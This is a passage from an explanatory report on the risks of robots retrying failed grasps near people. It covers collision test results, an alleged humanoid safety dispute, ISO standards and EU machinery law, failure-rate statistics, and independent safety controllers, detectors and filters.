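This makes a retry riskier than an ordinary grasp, even if the robot makes the same movement. Suppose someone packs boxes beside the robot in the invented warehouse, and their hand is near the cup in 10 of the 1,000 grasps. If half of those 10 grasps miss because the hand nudges the cup, then a hand is nearby in 5 of the day's 50 misses, or 10%, compared with 1% of all grasps. If the hand stays where it is, a retry is ten times as likely as an ordinary grasp to bring the gripper close to it. An operator who estimated *r* from ordinary grasps could therefore set it about ten times too low.

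Cui and colleagues tested how well policies avoid hands, though not after a failure. They trained eight policies on 19,664 simulated demonstrations without collisions. The policies then had to complete tasks while steering around a simulated hand holding an object. Any forbidden contact ended the run and counted as a failure. These are the success rates for five of the eight, with 150 runs behind each figure:

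| Policy | Still hand | Moving hand | Unfamiliar hand pose and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.3% | 50.7% | 42.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 50.7% | 54.7% | 50.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | 44.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| UniVLA | 18.0% | 30.0% | 19.3% |

Cui and colleagues classify VLA-JEPA and UniVLA as based on world models. Both did worse than π0.5 in all three conditions, VLA-JEPA by 5 to 11 percentage points. The policies also differ in their earlier training, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of prediction, but the results don't suggest that a world model makes a robot better at avoiding hands.

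The policies were less dangerous than their success rates suggest. With unfamiliar hands, π0.5 failed in 48.7% of its runs but collided in only 10%, so about four in five failures involved no collision. Cui and colleagues describe robots that hesitated, wavered until time ran out, got stuck in awkward positions or picked up the wrong object. Such failures waste time but needn't hurt anyone.

Still, a collision in one run out of ten is far too many with a real hand. A conventional motion planner with privileged information about the simulated scene had no collisions and succeeded 87% of the time. Some of π0.5's collisions may have been light touches, because contact alone can end a run. The simulated hands also moved steadily along a line or around a circle, which made them easier to avoid than a person who suddenly reaches for the same cup.

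Another of Cui and colleagues' tests more closely resembles the situation after a failure. They had π0.5 work around obstacles on a table, then changed one thing at a time. Moving the objects raised the collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%, while the success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%. Starting the arm in a different position raised the collision rate to 4.7%, but the success rate also rose slightly. A failed grasp often moves an object and leaves the arm in an unusual position, so collisions may well be more common during recovery, and an operator who tracked only the success rate would not notice the increase.

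Defenders of learned recovery can reasonably reply that the robot needn't work out why it missed. It could pause after every miss and retry only if a separate sensor detects nobody within reach. This would remove most of the extra risk, but a person packing next to the robot would block many of its retries. The more people around the robot, the less learned recovery would help keep the work going under this rule.

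### Repeated contact and force

Every retry is another chance to touch someone. If each try has a 2% chance of touching a hand and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one touch in three tries is about 6%. Later tries may also use more force. Gripping more firmly is right if the cup was slippery, but if it slipped because a finger was in the way, a firmer grip could crush the finger.

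The risk is greater when the robot holds a sharp tool. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments in which the German Aerospace Center tested a lightweight arm with tools such as a screwdriver and a knife on soft materials, including lamb tissue. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deeply. A recovery policy that treats resistance as a failed attempt might push the tool in again.

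How badly a contact hurts someone also depends on the robot's strength, which is part of a dispute over humanoids. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a US federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

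Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports the complaint's allegations that impact tests on a model called F.02 produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull, and that a malfunctioning robot left a gash three-quarters of an inch deep in a steel refrigerator door. Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, gives the depth as a quarter of an inch. Thubron also reports that Figure denies the allegations, says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and intends to discredit his claims in court.

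These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and neither report links the gash to a recovery attempt. But if the impact figures are right, a single contact with a robot like this could be fatal, and limiting the force of each retry would matter more than how many retries there are.

The objection is easier to answer for weaker robots. Engineers can cap the number of tries and the grip force, and have the arm stop when it meets unexpected resistance. Capping the tries prevents few recoveries, because later tries seldom succeed. But it rules out the repeated tries that helped some of the policies trained with RaC finish their tasks.

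### Surprise and trust

Two further objections concern how people react to robots. Both are plausible but based more on reasoning than on tests with robots that improvise.

People work safely beside a machine partly because they learn how it moves. Someone who has watched an arm carry cups to a shelf all morning knows where to keep their hands. A robot running GEN-1 would be harder to work beside when it handles a loose washer, because it sometimes brings in its other hand. A coworker leaning past the idle arm would have no warning that it was about to move.

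A robot could give that warning by pausing, sounding a signal and backing away before each new attempt. Policies trained with RaC already learn to return to a familiar position before trying again, which should be easier for a bystander to recognise than a new movement each time. A robot that always recovers in the same way is less flexible, but it may not need much flexibility to recover from simple misses.

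Repeated success could also make people careless. After seeing a robot fold 200 boxes without help, a worker may stop watching it and start reaching across its path. If the robot recovers smoothly from most of its mistakes, the worker may hardly notice that it makes any. A less capable robot that stops after every mistake at least reminds people nearby that it can fail.

Reliable lifts and car brakes also make users less alert, but few people would make them less reliable for that reason. Trust is dangerous only when it exceeds what the machine can do. This could easily happen with learned recovery, because someone who has seen a robot recover from a hundred missed grasps may conclude that it can also handle emergencies, which those recoveries don't show. An operator could counter this by recording every retry and showing workers how many succeeded and how many failed.

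### A home with a child

The break-even calculation can give a different result in a home. In a fenced warehouse cell, a retry keeps a person out of a dangerous place, but in a kitchen people are already near the robot. If the robot drops a cup and stops, an adult can pick it up, which is hardly more dangerous than picking up any other cup. If the robot retries, the arm moves again while a child may be within reach, possibly going after the cup they saw fall.

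The table compares 50 misses in three settings, again assuming that 80% of retries work. The risks are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Setting | Risk per visit by a person | Risk per retry | Total without retries | Total with one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced cell, power left on during visits | 10 | 1 | 500 | 150 |
| Fenced cell, power locked off during visits | 1 | 1 | 50 | 60 |
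| Kitchen with a child nearby | 1 | 5 | 50 | 260 |

With these numbers, retrying cuts the risk by more than two-thirds in the first cell, raises it slightly in the second, and makes it about five times as high in the kitchen. A home robot would take far longer to miss 50 grasps, but that changes all the kitchen totals equally, so the comparison stays the same.

A more capable robot would not necessarily change the answer. Even if every retry in the kitchen worked, the total would be 250, because nearly all of the risk comes from the movement itself. The robot would have to make each retry safer, for instance by moving slowly and gently or by waiting until the child had left the room. To wait, it would have to detect a child reliably, including one crouching behind a counter, but it wouldn't have to predict what the cup will do.

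The results would differ in other homes. If the robot drops a glass in the home of a frail person who lives alone, a call for help may lead them to bend down among the broken glass, so the risk per visit is no longer small. If something goes wrong while the robot is holding a hot pan, waiting for an adult could leave the pan within a child's reach. The robot should then move even though the child is nearby, preferably in a way engineers have chosen and tested beforehand, such as sliding the pan slowly to the back of the stove.

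## What safety rules and independent safeguards ask for

When engineers choose a movement in advance, such as sliding a hot pan to the back of the stove, they can count how often it goes wrong. Safety rules for machines rely on such evidence. The rules don't forbid movements that a policy generates on the spot, but they push engineers to protect people by some other means, so that nobody gets hurt when one fails.

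### Which standards cover which robots

Standards are voluntary in themselves, but following the right one is usually a manufacturer's easiest way to show that a machine meets the law. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers only robots in industrial settings and excludes healthcare robots, household products and service robots that the public can reach. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine, presumably because the hazards depend on the robot's gripper, load and location. Part 2 covers the complete installation.

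According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the 2025 edition spells out functional-safety requirements that earlier wording only implied. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its controls working correctly. For example, a scanner must stop the arm when someone comes close.

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, covers people working beside a robot without a fence. Engineers can either keep enough distance that the robot always stops before a person reaches it, or allow contact but limit the force and pressure to what each part of the body can tolerate. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporated much of this material.

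| Robot | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arm at an industrial site | ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Current edition from 2025 |
| Robot that needs power to stay upright, at an industrial site | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| Robot that helps people at home or in care | ISO 13482 | First published in 2014 |

The middle row covers humanoids in warehouses. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 to fill the gap, and the German standards body DIN lists a European version that began in January 2026. So there is not yet a finished standard written for humanoids in warehouses. The draft excludes dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids, so the finished standard may not cover everything a robot carries.

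### What EU law requires after a missed grasp

The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers of machines sold in the EU to consider foreseeable abnormal situations as well as normal use. A missed grasp is easily foreseeable, so the risk assessment has to include what the robot does next.

If a robot has what the Regulation calls self-evolving behaviour, its control system must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". The robot may improvise, but only within the task and space the manufacturer has defined. GEN-1 probably stays within these limits when it brings in its other hand to adjust a washer, as long as the movement space includes the reach of both arms. Reaching outside that space for a falling box would break the rule.

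Other requirements affect recovery. Nothing the robot holds may fall or be ejected, and nothing may prevent the robot from stopping. A robot that keeps learning at a customer's site must not change its settings in a way that could create a hazard. Where relevant, the robot must also communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. A world action model could show them its generated video, but if the video always shows the grasp succeeding, it would mislead them just before a miss.

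A requirement applies only where the corresponding hazard exists, so in practice the rule about falling objects doesn't ban every gripper that ever drops a cup, even though its literal wording would. The rule matters for a robot that could drop a pan of oil, since a dropped paper cup hardly counts as a hazard. If the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet a requirement fully, the design still has to come as close as possible.

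The law is less clear for home robots. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use where EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover them. It doesn't define a household appliance, so it isn't obvious whether a humanoid that folds laundry would count as one.

### When recovery becomes a safety function

The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Whether a robot's recovery behaviour meets this definition depends on what the manufacturer relies on it for. Going back for a missed cup is a safety function if a care-home robot's manufacturer relies on it to keep hot tea off someone's lap, but not if a warehouse robot does it to keep the packing going, even if the two robots and their policies are identical.

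Part A of the Regulation's first annex lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers must have these assessed by an independent body, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Regulation on machinery products*. Only the learned safety system needs this assessment, so a policy with no safety function doesn't require it. Conventional devices that detect people, such as laser scanners, are listed in Part B, which has separate procedures.

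The criteria for Part A include uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology and a lack of suitable standards. Both seem to fit learned safety systems well.

People disagree about whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stops learning before anyone uses it, as most of the policies in the experiments described so far do. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance blog, argues that it does, because the model's behaviour evolved during training. That reading would bring most learned safety components under independent assessment. But the Regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after sale, which better fits a system that keeps learning than one with fixed weights. A manufacturer whose safety argument relies on a trained network would be wise to plan for independent assessment until the authorities settle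 the question.

In their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry groups warned that people may interpret and apply some provisions differently. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which opposed any delay, said the groups wanted independent assessment of AI systems to start at least 24 months after the Commission's official guide had settled the topic. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for a delay to the cybersecurity provisions.

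The Machinery Regulation's general start date is still 20 January 2027. Machines lawfully placed on the market before then under the older Machinery Directive can stay on sale. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted in July 2026, changed the rules for AI in machinery. The Commission must now set out the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in additions to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

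Manufacturers may therefore have to work for a year and a half without those details. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, notes that the existing health and safety requirements apply in full until then. Manufacturers can also rely on standards written for the EU's AI Act once these are available. According to draft minutes from April 2026, the Machinery Expert Group (2026) heard that the Commission was reviewing about 670 older machinery standards and would restrict their legal effect where they don't cover new requirements such as AI safety. A robot could then meet an established standard in full, and its manufacturer could still have to show that its learned parts meet the new requirements.

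### A failure rate that someone can check

The reliability of a safety function that people depend on needs to be described precisely. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related controls, grades these controls from a to e by how often they fail dangerously. Performance level d, a common target for robots, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show this purely by testing. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e<sup>−*rn*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* hours without a failure, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that

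failure rate ≤ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours, *n* has to be 3 million hours, or 342 years for one robot running day and night. A thousand robots could finish in about four months, but a single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Strictly, the count would also start again whenever the developer retrained the policy.

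Engineers don't test ordinary safety hardware this way, because they can calculate its failure rate from its parts. Suppose two switches can each cut the power to an arm, each fails once in 100,000 hours, and the robot checks both every day. If the switches fail independently, both will be broken at once about 2.4 times in a billion hours. A shared cause such as overheating is more likely to disable both. If 2% of failures have such a cause, the pair fails about twice in 10 million hours, which still meets level d.

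A neural network doesn't have parts with known failure rates. Its mistakes come from its input rather than from wear, and two copies of the same network will make the same mistake on the same image. So an engineer can't get from one failure in a thousand to one in a million by installing a second copy.

### GEN-1's unbroken runs

We can also use the rule of three to judge how much to conclude from a robot's best runs. Generalist reports several long runs in which GEN-1 needed no help. The table's third column gives the highest failure rate consistent with each run at 95% confidence. The last column gives the chance that a robot with a 99% success rate, the average Generalist reports for GEN-1, would have such a run.

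| Task | Successes in a row | Failure rate could be as high as | Chance of this run at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% | About 1 in 70 million |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3% | 37% |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.5% | 42% |

The block run is more impressive than the others, because a robot with a 1% failure rate would almost never complete it without a failure. The bounds hold only if Generalist didn't choose these runs because they had no failures, and it doesn't explain how it chose them. If a robot succeeded on 99% of boxes, a company that recorded ten runs of 200 boxes would have about a three in four chance of getting at least one run without a failure.

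These runs are also very short by the standards of functional safety. GEN-1 sorted car parts for a little over an hour without help. By the rule of three, that only rules out rates above about three interventions an hour, which is three million times the limit for level d. The two rates measure different things, since most interventions wouldn't involve danger, and a robot could knock someone's hand and carry on without needing help. A warehouse can still do very well with a packing robot like GEN-1 that fails once in 200 boxes, as long as its failures don't injure anyone.

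### Limits that hold whatever the policy does

The usual way to protect people is to add a safety controller that is separate from the learned policy. It enforces limits on speed, force and reach by slowing or stopping the arm, and it also stops the arm if a scanner detects that a person is too close. The controller applies these rules regardless of why the policy chose a movement, so it treats a retry the same way as an ordinary grasp.

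With this arrangement, engineers have to show a failure rate only for the scanner, the controller and the brakes. The policy can be any size, and the developer can retrain it every week, as long as the policy can't change the limits.

The distance at which the arm has to start stopping follows from some simple arithmetic:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + margins

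For example, a person might walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while its arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. If the system needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop the arm, the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres before the arm stops. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it brakes and, if it slows evenly, another 0.15 metres while braking. Together they cover 0.89 metres, before adding margins for measurement errors and an outstretched hand.

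At half the speed with the same brakes, the arm stops in 0.15 seconds and the distance falls to 0.49 metres. It can therefore slow down as someone approaches and stop only when they get very close, so it can keep doing more of its work.

The policy shouldn't be responsible for stopping the arm, because by the same calculation each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres to the required distance. The policies in *LIBERO-Recover* used a new image every 0.4 seconds, which would make that distance 1.67 metres even if they always recognised a person immediately. Many arms can't reach that far, so the robot would have to stop for people it couldn't touch.

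1X's system from January 2026 is a more extreme case. Its robot, NEO, moved for five seconds on each plan, in which time a person can walk 8 metres. Because the plan also took time to compute, the image it was based on was about 17 seconds old by the end of the movement, long enough for someone to walk 27 metres. Video-based policies such as DreamZero react much faster, but developers would still need to demonstrate how often these policies fail to notice people, and none discussed here has published that rate.

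### What distance and force limits miss

A separate layer works best when the danger comes from the arm itself and stopping removes it. Recovery often involves dangers of other kinds.

A force limit is only a good safeguard when the contact is fairly blunt. Pressing on a square centimetre of skin with 50 newtons may hurt, but the same force through a centimetre of knife edge a tenth of a millimetre wide produces a hundred times the pressure. A hot pan can burn someone with almost no force. The controller would therefore need information about what the robot is holding, which may come from the same cameras and models that the layer was supposed to make unnecessary. A factory can avoid the problem by allowing only cool, blunt objects at that station, but a home robot that cooks has to handle knives and hot pans.

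Stopping the arm doesn't stop an object that has already left it. A cup that slips from a height of 1.2 metres hits the floor in about half a second. If the arm was moving at 1 metre per second, the cup lands roughly half a metre further on, so a lower speed limit makes it land closer to the robot. But if the cup holds hot tea, the splash can still reach someone who is allowed to stand next to a slow arm.

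Falls are an even harder problem because cutting the power, the simplest safe action for a bolted-down arm, may topple a humanoid. A falling 1.7-metre robot can hit someone 1.7 metres away, almost twice the separation distance in the example. The safety layer therefore has to keep the robot balanced or lower it in a controlled way, and the failure rate of that behaviour has to be demonstrated too.

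Engineers still have options for all three. They can put lids on cups, use a gripper that stays closed when the power fails, or give a home robot a wheeled base that can't tip over. They can calculate or test how often these measures fail.

### Detectors that learn what normal looks like

Learned safeguards might cover some of what the fixed limits miss. For example, a failure detector could flag a slipping cup or a cable that has come loose, even if nobody wrote a rule for either.

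*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built from a small world model trained only on ordinary runs of a two-armed robot. The model predicts a compressed version of the robot's next sensor readings. The detector raises an alarm if the prediction is badly wrong or the model is very uncertain. For example, a robot in a data centre might drop a cable while trying to plug it in. Its arms might still move normally, but the camera would show a dropped cable where the model had predicted a connected one. The detection rate was 3.8% better than that of the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth of the trainable parameters.

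World models tend to predict success, which makes them poor at foreseeing a missed grasp but may help them detect one afterwards. If a model always predicts a lifted cup, its prediction will be clearly wrong when the gripper comes up empty.

Ward and colleagues set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a method that gives a statistical guarantee without assuming how the errors are distributed. Suppose engineers record 99 ordinary runs and note the largest prediction error in each. They sort these errors from low to high and use the 95th as the threshold. If the next ordinary run comes from the same conditions, it has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm.

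That is a guarantee about false alarms, but safety depends on how often the detector misses a real failure, which can't be measured from ordinary runs. A similar guarantee that it misses at most one failure in a thousand would need recordings of at least 999 failures from the conditions in which the robot will work. Neither guarantee holds if the warehouse then changes its lighting or its cups.

The detector also responds to anything unfamiliar, whether or not it is dangerous. In a simulated pushing task, Ward and colleagues' detector flagged changes in both friction and colour. A change in friction could matter a great deal to someone nearby, but a change in colour probably wouldn't. If an alarm only makes the robot pause, false alarms are a nuisance, but an operator who gets too many will be tempted to raise the threshold.

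### Filters that share the policy's blind spots

A safety filter acts earlier. It predicts where the policy's proposed action would lead, and replaces that action if nothing the robot did afterward could then prevent a failure. Engineers have long built such filters to prevent collisions, using equations for how the robot moves, but equations for spilling are much harder to write.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore uses a world model in place of the equations. People label images as failures or not, and a classifier learns from those labels to recognise failure in the world model's compressed description of the scene. The filter then learns, inside the world model, to estimate when the robot can still avoid failure. In experiments, it kept a robot arm from spilling a bag's contents, including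 while a person was steering the arm.

The filter depends on accurate predictions. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy warn that such a filter can confidently classify an unfamiliar, risky situation as safe. Their version also steers the robot away from situations where the world model is very uncertain, again with a threshold set by conformal prediction. This should help when unfamiliar situations raise the model's uncertainty, but it won't help when the model is confident in a wrong prediction. A model trained mostly on successful grasps may be quite confident that the next one will succeed.

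If the filter is built from the world model that a policy already contains, the filter and the policy can make the same mistake at the same moment. Reusing that model does save the work of building another one, and it has already been trained on the right robot.

Suppose a policy proposes a failing action once in 100 grasps. A filter that independently misses one failing action in ten would let one through every 1,000 grasps. If the filter instead used the released Cosmos Policy's own value estimates and blocked any action with a value of 0.5 or below, it would do much less. In Xu and colleagues' test, 79% of the failures scored above 0.5, so about one grasp in 127 would still fail, compared with one in 100 without the filter. The filter would also have blocked about three in ten of the actions that worked. These were failed tasks in a simulator rather than injuries, but there is no obvious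 reason why the same model would be better at predicting injuries.

A filter with a different model, different training data and preferably different sensors should share fewer mistakes with the policy. For example, a touch sensor can detect a slip that no camera shows. Models with different names are not necessarily independent, because many robotics teams start from the same few open video generators. Teams can check for shared mistakes by collecting the policy's failures and counting how many the filter also misses.

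For now, a learned detector or filter is most useful as an extra check that can stop the robot, in addition to the fixed limits, in places where stopping is safe. If an operator lets people get closer because of that check, the check becomes a safety function and needs a known failure rate.

### A safety case that doesn't depend on recovery

A safety case is an argument, with evidence for each step, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The outline below is for a hypothetical packing station where a fixed arm puts cool, empty plastic cups into boxes and a person works beside it. The arm is allowed to retry after a miss, and the operator relies on those retries only to keep the work going.

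1. *The policy can't exceed the limits.* A separate controller caps speed, force and reach. Engineers test it by replacing the policy with random and deliberately bad commands, including a maximum-speed movement towards a dummy.
2. *The limits work often enough.* Calculations for the scanner, controller and brakes show that together they meet performance level d. The evidence includes measured stopping times with the heaviest load.
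3. *Stopping is safe at any moment.* The arm doesn't need power to stay up, the gripper stays closed when the power fails, and a dropped cup can't hurt anyone.
4. *The analysis includes the retries.* The controller allows two retries per cup and makes the arm pause before each. The risk estimate uses measurements taken after misses, when a hand is more likely to be near the cup, and not the average over all grasps.
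5. *People still shut the robot down before they clear a fault.* The operator checks this on site, because a robot that rarely needs help gives workers little practice.
6. *Changes reopen the case.* A new gripper, load or layout requires a new analysis. A new policy requires a repeat of the fourth step, since it may miss or retry differently.

A reviewer can test whether the safety case depends on recovery by imagining a policy that never recovers and moves erratically within its limits after every miss. The case doesn't depend on recovery if the person at the station would still be acceptably safe, even though productivity would collapse. If a step in the argument fails, it contains an unstated assumption that recovery protects the person.

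The fourth step probably has the least evidence. Almost none of the recovery experiments so far recorded how close the robot came to people or how hard it touched things. An operator can measure both in a trial with a dummy hand and a force sensor.

### What it would take to claim more

An operator who wants to claim that retries make the site safer because fewer people go in to clear faults must compare the same site with and without retries. The comparison needs to cover the number of visits, how workers carried them out, the number of retries near people, and any contacts or near misses.

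Claiming that recovery itself prevents injuries takes far more evidence. Suppose a care-home robot hands out 100 cups of hot tea a day and one in 1,000 starts to slip, which is one slip every ten days. If every slip the robot fails to catch counts as a dangerous failure, staying below one dangerous failure per million hours means missing at most one slip in about 4,200, a recovery rate of 99.98%. The best policies in *LIBERO-Recover* recovered from about half of the simplest failures.

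By the rule of three, showing this would take 12,500 slips, all of them caught. Waiting for them to happen naturally would again take 342 years. But testers can cause slips on purpose, and at two minutes each, 12,500 would take about 17 days of robot time. It is harder to know whether the staged slips resemble real ones, which can involve wet cups, loose handles and people who grab at the cup as it slips.

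Such a test would therefore need a written list of the ways a cup can slip, drawn from records of real slips as well as the testers' imagination. It would need to include some kinds of slip that the developers hadn't seen, to check whether the skill carries over. It would have to measure where the tea went and whether the arm touched anyone, because a robot could save the cup and scald the person. The policy would have to stay fixed or be retested after each update. Because the recovery would be a learned safety function, it might also need independent assessment in the EU.

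The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to remove or reduce a risk through design before they add protective measures for what remains. In the care home, that means starting with a lid on the cup and tea that isn't hot enough to scald.
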